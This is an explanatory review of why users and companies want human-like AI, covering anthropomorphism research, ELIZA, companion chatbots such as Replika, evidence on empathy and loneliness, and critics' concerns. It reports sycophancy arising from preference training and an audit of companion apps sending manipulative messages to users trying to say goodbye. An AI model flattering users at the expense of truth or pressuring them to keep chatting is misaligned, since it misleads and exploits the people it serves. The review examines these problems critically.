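# Demand for human-like AI: why users and firms want it, and what safety problems follow

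## What makes an AI seem human, and why people respond to it

A conversational AI system is a program that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that replies in the same way. The best-known examples, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many of these systems seem human to some degree. Their replies use the word "I", express sympathy, bring up things the user mentioned last week and keep a recognisable personality from one conversation to the next. Some of this impression comes from developers' deliberate choices, some from the human writing used to train the models, and much of the rest from users, who attribute human qualities to the systems.

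### Attribution, design and inner workings

*Anthropomorphism* means that a person attributes human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *Human-like design* means the features a developer adds or keeps that make a system seem human, such as a name, a voice, empathy or small talk. *Human-like inner workings* would be processes inside the model that resemble human understanding or feeling, however its replies sound.

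Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, criticise the literature on robots for using "anthropomorphism" to mean both how human a robot looks and what people attribute to it. In their example, people interpret the same robot differently. It has eyes in a face and moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, and another that it is politely giving way. An engineer who knows that the eyes play no part in the robot's vision may attribute nothing to it. On the paper's account, design cues prompt an attribution, the attribution shapes how the person responds, and the robot's later behaviour strengthens or corrects the first impression. Confusing design with attribution makes it hard to tell which is responsible when people work better with a human-like robot, and designers directly control only the design.

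Phillips and de Visser count only features that a designer intended to imitate people. That is too narrow for language models. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, a call for research, points out that models can produce human-like text by design or as a by-product of training. A developer who notices this by-product and leaves it in has chosen to keep it.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separate what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. A model's behaviour may justify talking *as if* it had goals or a memory, but whether it understands or feels anything is a further question, which they would ask separately for each capacity. They also draw on a distinction from psychology between agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure), since a person can credit a machine with one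 but not the other. Much of the argument over human-like AI can proceed without settling these questions, because people can grow attached to a system whether or not it has an inner life.

### The cues

Most of the features that make a system seem human fall into five groups.

| Group | What the user meets | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendliness, enthusiasm, sympathy | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |
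| Claims about itself | Statements that imply experiences, opinions or a human nature | "I think I am human at my core" |
| Relationship-building | Language that casts the system as a friend or partner | "Consider me […] your cyber BFF" |
| Memory | References to what the user said before | "How did Tuesday's interview go?" (invented) |
| Voice or face | Speech, an animated figure, a portrait | "Hmm, let me think", spoken after a pause (invented) |

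Tone is the main carrier of *warmth*, the quality in a reply that leads people to infer friendliness and good intent.

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification, with 17 kinds of human-like behaviour. It is based on 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations, plus replies to 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to draw out such behaviour. The list is useful for its range, but it is weak evidence of how common each kind is. The researchers chose half of the 2,000 replies because they contained words such as "I" and "you", and they interpreted replies generously, counting an opening "I see", for example, as a reference to having a body. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

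A single sentence can carry several cues. *Cyber BFF* discusses a reply in which a chatbot describes a "heartfelt" exchange as feeling authentic. One user may take this as a sign of emotion and come to depend on the system, while another may take it as self-awareness and overestimate what the system can do. Even the disclosure "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions" can work as a cue, because it is in the first person and implies that the speaker can assess itself.

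### ELIZA

People responded to such cues long before language models existed. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the word between them without using its meaning, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

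ELIZA even had a crude memory. The program stored some sentences containing the word "my" and could bring one back later when it found no keyword in the user's input. In the sample conversation, one result looks like insight to a reader. The user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether this is connected with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here", which the user had mentioned near the start.

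Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers, so the evidence is anecdotal. He explained the effect by comparing ELIZA to a psychiatrist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they credited the program with understanding it lacked. Weizenbaum saw a danger in such a simple program creating this illusion.

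The name *ELIZA effect* now covers any case in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies. Researchers disagree about whether it applies to language models in the same way. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, as discussed by Freire and colleagues, observe that the impression of a speaker soon fades with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression can last without being correct, and that better performance might simply make the effect stronger. That seems right, but ELIZA's templates are also a poor guide to what a far more complex system can or cannot do.

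### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues tested the anecdote with experiments. The best known tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine and some on an identical machine in another room. The researchers reasoned that people give kinder answers to someone who asks about himself than to a third party. Ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The researchers had removed nearly every human-like cue, and the program even called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

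*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes further experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own "team", even while denying that a machine warranted social treatment. Nass and colleagues concluded that the response is automatic. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which on their account involves a conscious belief. For example, someone can be polite to a machine without believing that it has feelings.

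Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did not replicate the politeness result. The study followed the original procedure with 132 people, where the original had ten per condition, and found average ratings of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as social while it is new and stop once it is familiar, which would mean that chatbots will lose the effect too. Heyselaar acknowledges another possibility, that participants today may assume all computers share data and so have been polite on both machines. Because the original samples were so small, the first result may also have been partly due to chance.

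Neither experiment settles much about chatbots. The early studies typically used single sessions with simple machines that kept no record of the user. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study, argues that the social response should extend to language models because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is reasonable, but the failed replication is a good reason to test it on current systems before relying on it.

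### Why some people respond more than others

People differ in how strongly they show the response, so it is not purely automatic. The three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) is the leading account of this variation.

*Elicited agent knowledge* is the knowledge that a thing brings to mind. People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from the human case, especially when the thing looks or acts like a person. Children, who learn about people before they learn much about other agents, do this often. *Effectance motivation* is the need to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a puzzling object as if it had intentions lets a person guess what it will do next. *Sociality motivation* is the need for company, which leads people who lack human connection to find it elsewhere.

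Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), tested whether the need to predict a machine's behavior leads people to see it as human-like. In a survey of 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (correlation 0.52). Frustration could explain that, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 32 people rated 30 gadgets. One was an alarm clock that runs away or jumps on its owner when the owner presses snooze. Half the participants read that the owner could program which of the two it did, and half read that it might do either. Gadgets described as unpredictable scored 2.02 for human-like mental states on a seven-point scale, against 1.69 for predictable ones. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are near the bottom of the scale, so participants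 attributed little mind to either kind of gadget.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), participants who more strongly wanted company, support or someone to talk to tended to attribute more human qualities to a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 183 people to either play word games or talk with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The finding is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign the desire for company. They also suggest that wanting connection may matter more than loneliness itself, since chronically lonely people sometimes withdraw from others.

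All three factors plausibly apply to language models. Until recently only people could keep up a varied conversation, so fluent text makes readers think of a person. A model's replies are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour to someone who wants company.

### How a language model comes to sound human

A developer begins by training a model on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. The model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including confessions, jokes and love letters. It can imitate countless speakers and has no settled personality of its own.

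*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. A chatbot's examples are typically conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully, and they teach the model to answer in that one voice. Some researchers think this training selects a character already present in the model's original training text.

The next stage is *preference training*, which moves the model towards replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate higher. In a common version, raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model to score replies in a way that fits the raters' choices. If two replies have scores *a* and *b*, developers usually model the chance that a rater prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. If raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal replies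 60% of the time, its score will be about 0.4 higher, and training will push the chatbot towards warmth for everybody, including people who prefer the less warm reply.

A chatbot can come to seem human without anyone in this process deciding that it should. *Cyber BFF* objects that the usual methods include no check on whether a reply that suits a person also suits a machine. A friendly remark that means something from a person who will stand by it may be empty from a system with no such commitment.

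In *character training*, developers deliberately give a model a stable personality and values. They might write down traits such as curiosity or candour and reward replies that fit them. Other human-like cues need no training. A company can give a chatbot a name and a backstory in instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and can create the appearance of memory by saving notes about the user and adding them to the model's input.

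Preference training can also produce *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. If raters favour replies that agree with them, training will reward agreement. This mechanism requires no motive, and *Cyber BFF* criticises the word "sycophancy" for suggesting one.

### Where the disagreement lies

The same model can power very different products. A *companion app*, such as Replika, is mainly for an ongoing social or romantic relationship with an AI character. Companies sell a *general assistant*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for many tasks, though some people use it as a companion. The distinction therefore describes what companies sell better than what users do, and a finding about one kind of product may not apply to the other.

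There are three competing views on how human AI systems should seem. One is that people want human-like AI and benefit from it. Another is that developers should not make AI seem human. The third is that a human-like character can make a model safer, a view that doesn't depend on what users enjoy. The disagreement rests on five questions, most of which evidence can help answer. Do users prefer human-like systems, as experiments in ten countries have tried to find out? Is human-like AI profitable for the companies that supply it? Does attachment to an AI harm people, and if so, whom? Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate? Does users' attachment to a model make it harder for a developer to change or withdraw it?

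## The view that people want human-like AI and benefit from it

The companies that sell human-like AI defend it, as do users who say it has helped them and researchers who have measured some benefit. In the Pioneers of AI podcast interview *Replika is building your next friend*, Replika's founder Eugenia Kuyda says the app began after a close friend died. She built a chatbot from his text messages so she could keep talking to him, and noticed that people who had never met him confided in it too. Replika has since attracted more than 30 million users. Kuyda says they want to feel understood and to have someone there at any hour, whether they treat it as a friend, a mentor or a lover. She expects the embarrassment about using it to fade, as it did with online dating.

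Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends human-like AI on the grounds that users can choose whether they want it. In October 2025 he announced a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend or respond in a very human-like way, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing", as PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reported. In the same announcement, he promised erotica for verified adults. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), compared its approach to the age limits on R-rated films.

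Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Conversation is the easiest way for most people to use a computer, because they already know how to do it.
2. People open up to a listener who seems to care, and are readier to seek help from one.
3. Company relieves loneliness, and an AI can supply some of it.
4. Adults may choose their own relationships, including ones that other people find strange.

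Defenders conclude that developers should offer human-like AI to adults who want it. The premise about choice is moral, and it could justify allowing such products even if nobody benefited much from them. To show that people do benefit, defenders also need the factual premises.

### Conversation and empathy

Anyone who can hold a conversation can use a chatbot without learning menus or commands. Mitja Kara, in a post on the benefits and drawbacks of anthropomorphism, cites research in which human-like communication tended to make systems more usable and likeable, especially in social roles. In one study, elderly patients were more likely to keep up their exercises when a socially engaging robot guided them. Kara also lists greater trust as a benefit, but it is one only if the system deserves that trust. The convenience of talking to a chatbot does not by itself justify giving it social features,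 because a program can understand and reply in plain English without a name, a sense of humour or any show of sympathy.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a research review, links empathic care to greater trust and engagement, and a lack of empathy to frustration and avoidance of care. It also argues that an AI could plausibly be empathic without feeling anything, because health researchers usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

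The main evidence that chatbots come across as empathetic is an October 2025 review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). It found 15 studies comparing chatbots with healthcare professionals, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. Both exceptions concerned dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave ChatGPT an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. At that level, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. Results ranged from an advantage of about one standard deviation for dermatologists to an advantage of about two for ChatGPT over the staff who answer patients' complaints.

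Researchers typically took a question that a real patient had posted online or sent to a clinic, and asked people to score a chatbot's answer and a professional's answer without knowing which was which. The raters were clinicians, students, lay people or other patients, and none of them had asked the question themselves. They judged only text, reading transcripts in the one study with spoken conversations. Only two studies involved professionals replying to their own patients. In the best-known study, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic and 4.6% of the doctors', but these doctors were answering strangers for free on Reddit, a setting unlikely to show doctors at their most empathetic.

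Other details weaken the result further. Fourteen of the studies measured empathy with unvalidated tools, mostly a single question. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, tells general readers that the raters used "validated assessment tools", but the review he co-wrote found just one study that did. Length also matters. In one study, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not. Howcroft and colleagues also cite an experiment on emotional-support chats in which the advantage of AI-assisted replies disappeared once users learned where the replies came from. A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion from eight studies, but it includes some of the same ones, so it adds little independent support.

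Howcroft and colleagues reply, fairly, that clinicians increasingly communicate by text alone and that the findings are relevant to this kind of care. The review is good evidence that chatbots can write replies that readers find caring, but not that patients disclose more or seek help sooner, which is the premise. Howcroft and colleagues themselves call the clinical relevance uncertain.

### Relief from loneliness

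Defenders of this view can cite experiments on people who talked with AI themselves. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors, that the app made users less lonely. In their first experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

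| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion did about as well as a human stranger. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it did better than YouTube, because the fall in the YouTube group was not statistically significant. But the companion's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, and the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 2.4, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check, although they report that the results hold with them included.

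In a second experiment, one group talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered a daily questionnaire. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness fell during sessions every day, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, but the relief wore off by the next day. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but at about the same rate in the control group, so this decline is not evidence of a lasting effect. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), is more careful on this point than the working paper and describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

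In the experiment that bears most directly on human-like design, De Freitas and colleagues used the same language model throughout and changed its instructions. Among 1,381 participants, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 after a chat with a formal assistant, but did not change significantly after a chat with a bot that could handle only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. The researchers argue that feeling heard explains most of the difference in loneliness. That may be right, but participants rated both at the end of the same session, so feeling less lonely could equally have made them feel heard. The researchers also changed the name, tone and typing notice together, and told the assistant to avoid personal interaction, which probably made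 it colder than everyday ChatGPT.

Asking people how lonely they are both before and after they use a friendly chatbot may prompt them to report an improvement. A final experiment asked only afterward, and the companion group still reported less loneliness than the group with the limited bot (25.6 against 36.9), so the short-term effect looks real.

It is less clear whether the benefit lasts. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness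 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, which measured loneliness minutes after a chat, because an AI can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it two weeks later.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that is broadly favourable about companions' effect on loneliness, suggests that human peers may offer something extra, such as a way into a wider circle of friends. First-year students are surrounded by such peers, so defenders can reply that companions are for people who aren't. That reply is reasonable but limited, because isolated people also have other options, such as keeping a journal.

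The psychologist Nicholas Epley, who helped develop the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, rejects the proposed mechanism. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by someone, and so creates no meaningful connection. De Freitas answers in Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief". The two positions only partly conflict, because relief and connection are different outcomes and a person might get one without the other.

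### What users say they get

Defenders of human-like AI often have in mind people who have no willing friend to text. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) talked to Vera, a 44-year-old with an autoimmune disorder, whose husband works long hours and whose family lives abroad. She says her options are "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot". Her companion is a customised version of Claude, though she had not been looking for an AI companion. Rob, a software engineer, began his AI relationship while caring for two ill relatives. He says that if a good friend had offered to take him to lunch and talk about his troubles, he would have gone, but nobody did. The article also reports that Vera's self-esteem has risen and that Rob has learned to accept praise, but these claims come from the chatbots and are not evidence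 that either person benefited.

Interviews with Replika users give a similar picture. Dogruel and colleagues interviewed 12 users for *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026). The users saw the app as supportive and non-judgemental, and grew closer to it as they told it more about themselves. They did not expect it to need anything back. Its memory failures annoyed them but did little to stop the relationship from deepening. Users in romantic relationships with Replika generally seem to understand what it is. The Debrief quotes a 62-year-old man who says the emotional connection feels real "even though intellectually I know she is an AI". If these relationships depended on deceiving the user, they would be much harder to justify as a choice.

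Human-likeness is only part of the attraction. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, who valued both human-like qualities, such as emotional resonance, and non-human ones. Kuyda puts constant availability, which no friend can offer, at the centre of Replika's appeal. A less human-like system might keep some of what these users like.

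All these people chose a companion and stayed with it, so their accounts cannot show what it would do for anyone else. App-store reviews have the same problem, because someone who felt no better after a week may have deleted the app without leaving a review. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, against 0.4% for ChatGPT, and that the reviewers who mentioned it gave Replika 4.7 stars on average, against 4.0 from others. Still, some of the reported benefits are too serious to dismiss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* covers a study in which 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The study could not check what would have happened without the app, but a defender can reasonably say that the benefit would matter a great deal even if the true share were small.

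### Adult choice

Defenders of AI companions do not propose assigning them to people at random, as experimenters do, so a disappointing trial may understate what willing users gain. A 28-day randomised trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), gives this some support. But the shift in preferences it reports is a problem for the defence. If using a chatbot changes whom people want to confide in, their later wish for one is partly a product of the chatbot, and is weaker evidence that it benefits them.

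De Freitas and colleagues found that people in the 15-minute experiment felt less lonely after talking to the AI than they had expected. Defenders can conclude that many people avoid AI companions because they underrate them. But if people are poor judges of what a chatbot will do for them, their choices are also a less reliable guide to their interests, whether they use one or avoid it.

Altman's comparison with films is similarly weak, because a film does not remember viewers or adjust to keep them company. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that the announcement came while OpenAI was under scrutiny for ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. Altman's condition, "only if you want it", is hard to reconcile with preference training, which does not tailor warmth to each user.

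Kuyda's defence is more cautious. She compares companions to nuclear power, which can do great good or great harm. She says an app designed to hold people's attention would go badly, while a good companion would notice that its user had not spoken to a friend for months and suggest writing to them. Replika admits only adults and charges subscriptions, which she thinks keeps its interests closer to those of its users. She also wants developers to train companions towards a measure of "human flourishing" that covers health, purpose and relationships with other people. In the interview, though, she only hopes to create that measure and has no results to report.

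For the view to hold, users would have to prefer human-like systems when they can compare them with plainer ones, not just tolerate the warmth because the product is useful. The relief these systems provide would have to last for months without turning into emotional dependence, especially for the loneliest users. Caring replies would have to stay accurate, because a patient who opens up to a chatbot and gets bad advice is worse off. Companies would also have to be able to profit from companions that sometimes tell people to log off and call a friend.

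## The view that AI should not be made to seem human

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, became an early critic of programs like it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He was also alarmed that some psychiatrists hoped to develop such programs into automated therapists. He thought some jobs require respect, understanding and love between people, and that nobody should give those jobs to a computer, however competent it becomes.

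Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who works on interface design, has objected since the 1980s to interfaces that use the word "I". He thinks people should feel in control of a tool and responsible for what they do with it, and that "I" suggests someone else is in charge. He would rather designers wrote "you" or stated the facts, so "I couldn't save your file" might become the more useful "The disk is full".

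These objections call for different remedies. A chatbot therapist that gave flat, impersonal replies might satisfy Shneiderman, but Weizenbaum would still object to using a chatbot as a therapist. Most of today's critics are closer to Shneiderman, because they object to particular features and to what those features lead people to do.

### From a friendly reply to a harm

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists 19 features that can make an AI seem human, from using the word "I" to having a human-like face, and describes how they could hurt people. The researchers think that seeing an AI as human-like is unlikely to do harm by itself, and that the danger comes from the trust and emotional attachment that can follow.

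Akbulut and colleagues trace the causes of harm most fully in their privacy example. Suppose a woman mentions a bad day to a chatbot. It expresses sadness and recalls that she had been dreading a meeting with her manager. She comes to feel that the chatbot knows her and cares about her, and she trusts it because she feels close to it. Akbulut and colleagues consider it proper for developers to seek trust based on a system's good performance, but not trust based on closeness. Because she trusts the chatbot, she tells it something she would normally tell only a close friend, such as that she has started drinking again. It replies with sympathy and without judgement, so she reveals more. A company now holds this information, and she may be unable to get it back. If it leaks, someone could use it to harass or blackmail her.

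Any step in this chain can fail. The user might take the sympathy for politeness, she might enjoy the conversation without disclosing anything private, or the company might protect her data. Akbulut and colleagues rely on users' self-reports for the step from trust to disclosure. Their map is therefore a good guide to what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often these harms occur.

They describe four other near-term harms:

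| Harm | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | An attached user adopts the AI's views or leaves decisions to it |
| Overreliance | A user follows bad medical, legal or financial advice |
| Violated expectations | An AI "partner" produces nonsense, and the user feels betrayed |
| False responsibility | A user feels guilty for neglecting the AI's supposed needs |

More speculatively, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people might withdraw from one another into easier relationships with AI, hear only agreement, and end up dissatisfied because nothing they give is truly returned. They call these wider social risks hypothetical, but think precaution is a reason to take them seriously. That reason is weaker if human-like AI also helps people, since removing the features would take away that help. They accept this, and ask developers to weigh each feature's benefits against the likelihood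 and severity of harm.

### Deception

Critics accuse ChatGPT's makers of deception even though nearly everyone who uses it knows that it is a program. They argue that this knowledge protects users less than one might expect. Coherent, responsive text gives an impression of a mind, and knowing where the text came from may not remove that impression. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing a face in the clouds.

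Freire and colleagues also describe a two-premise argument by Marchegiani. The first premise is that conversations with AI are likely to make users falsely believe that it has some human attributes. The second is that these false beliefs undermine users' autonomy, because people apply the norms of human relationships where they do not belong, so their actions no longer match their intentions. For example, someone who means to go to bed might stay up talking to a companion app because leaving feels rude.

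The second premise is too broad. A user who wrongly thinks a chatbot has a sense of humour need not make worse decisions as a result. The argument is much stronger for beliefs that guide what people do, such as the belief that a chatbot will keep a secret or would suffer if the user left. The first premise has a different weakness. As Nass argued, people can respond socially to a machine without holding any false belief about it. A company might still exploit that response without deceiving anyone.

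Defenders can go further and compare a chatbot to fiction, since novelists aren't lying when they invent characters. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, report the view that human-like design may be acceptable when users knowingly treat the system "as if" it were a person. The Replika user who says he knows intellectually that his partner is an AI seems to be doing this.

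This is a good answer to the charge of lying when users are adults who understand what they are doing, but the game can still harm them. Unlike theatregoers, chatbot users reveal real troubles and act on the advice they get, and a real company stores their conversations. The company also cannot assume that every user is playing. Mark Daley and Carson Johnston, writing in Western News, accuse AI companies of knowingly exploiting people's instinct to respond socially, and argue that the consequences can make human-like design deceptive and dishonest. On this view, what the company is trying to do is wrong even if many users see through it.

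### Overreliance and disclosure

Critics also say that human-like design leads people to rely on a system more than its quality warrants. Akbulut and colleagues worry most about people in crisis. A chatbot may imitate a sensitive professional well for most of a conversation, then give false information at a critical moment. If its tone stays equally caring, the user gets no warning that the information is unreliable.

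The link between seeming human and overreliance is less direct than this suggests. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. These correlations do not show what changing a chatbot's manner would do, but they suggest that an expert manner may be a bigger problem than a caring one. If so, a developer who removed the sympathy but kept the confident tone would leave the bigger problem in place.

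The argument about disclosure is stronger. Freire and colleagues point out that a user who seems to be confiding in a companion may really be giving information to the corporation that runs it. Human-like design makes this easier to forget than an online form with a company logo does.

Defenders count the same openness as a benefit, since a patient might tell a chatbot about a symptom he is too embarrassed to mention to a doctor. But Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare can also make people feel ashamed and less willing to share important information. The harm from disclosure depends largely on who receives the information and what they do with it, so strict limits on storing and using conversations could prevent much of the harm without changing the chatbot's personality. Critics can reply that companies break rules and lose data, so it is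 safer not to draw out secrets at all.

### Manipulation

A recommendation from a friend is more persuasive than an advertisement. Freire and colleagues worry that a trusted AI companion could casually suggest a product or promote an ideology while the user knows little about the company's commercial aims. Akbulut and colleagues add that a user can lose autonomy by handing over too many decisions, even if nobody intended to manipulate her.

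Some companies already use attachment in this way. Freire and colleagues cite an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found companion apps sending manipulative messages to users who tried to say goodbye. One app in the audit, Flourish, sent none, and Freire and colleagues conclude that the practice is a design choice companies could avoid.

That conclusion also helps defenders, because if a companion can exist without manipulating people, the argument counts only against the manipulation. To oppose all human-like companions, critics must also argue that companies cannot be trusted with this kind of influence. Ferrario and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that companies can profit from engagement while users and institutions bear the harm. Kuyda's answer is to charge for subscriptions, which removes the need to sell advertisements, but a subscription business still gains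 when a user feels too guilty to cancel.

### Responsibility

Shneiderman's worry about who is in charge matters more when people use software to help decide who gets a job or a benefit. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to "AI makes a decision" because it confuses a system's output with a person's decision to use it. People choose the training data, the objective and the threshold for acting on a score, so Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Freire and colleagues fear that companies will blame failures on their AI "agent", and cite research in which people divided responsibility between a system and its creators differently depending on whether the system was described as an agent or an instrument.

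Of the four arguments, this one does least to show that products should not seem human. Brookings is mainly concerned with the language of policy, and most of its complaints would apply equally to a scoring program with no human-like features. Freire and colleagues also note that current legal frameworks assign responsibility to people and organisations, not to tools. Giving software a friendly name does not remove a company's liability, but it may make customers less likely to hold the company to account and lawmakers more willing to treat the software as a responsible party.

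### How much depends on context

The strength of these arguments differs greatly between a cheerful language tutor and a chatbot that acts as a therapist for teenagers. Ferrario and colleagues searched for ethical work on human-like chatbots and, from 910 records, selected 22 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Most focused on risks, but together they did not support a general verdict for or against human-like design. Whether it is permissible depends on what the company discloses, where people use the system, and which human qualities its design encourages them to see in it.

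Ferrario and colleagues surveyed what ethicists have argued. Only six of the 22 studies they reviewed were empirical, and they did not assess the studies' quality. They also complain that some of the studies call for "appropriate" human-like features without defining the term. Telling designers that it depends on context is of little use without more detail, which some of the literature provides by urging special caution with children and in mental health. A frequently proposed remedy is to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this will not be enough if critics are right that people respond socially even when they know it.

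### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, worries about what will happen if many people come to believe that AI is conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) argued that developers could build a convincing imitation of consciousness within two or three years. It would speak fluently, have an empathetic personality and a long memory, and claim to have experiences and a sense of self. It would also appear to have its own motives, set its own goals and act with little supervision.

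The argument depends on how people judge consciousness. Nobody can observe it in another person, so people infer it from what others say and do. Many would make the same inference about such an AI, even if it felt nothing, and it would be very hard to prove them wrong. Suleyman expected some of them to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would divide society and draw attention away from the welfare of humans and animals.

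Suleyman would let AI keep some human qualities. He says he wants to build a supportive companion, and sums up his position as "Personality without personhood". Under his proposals, an AI would always present itself as an AI and never claim to suffer, feel jealous or want to live independently. Developers would also build in moments that break the illusion.

This would probably not be enough. Suleyman would keep many of the ingredients of seemingly conscious AI, such as memory and the ability to act, because they make AI useful. But a companion that remembers years of someone's life and replies with great sympathy may seem conscious to that person despite any disclaimers. Suleyman also claims that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if people engineer it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis that gives reason to doubt this. It examined dialogue collections commonly used in training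 and found that a fifth of the dialogues included statements that would sound human-like coming from an AI, such as a mention of crying at a film. Developers may therefore have to train such statements out, rather than just avoid adding them.

A year later, Suleyman directed the argument at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman objects that this is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about whether it has moral status, and people then treat that uncertainty as a sign that it might. He also objects that the constitution encourages human-like traits, which make Claude appear to have a self. He argues that consciousness probably arises only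 in living things.

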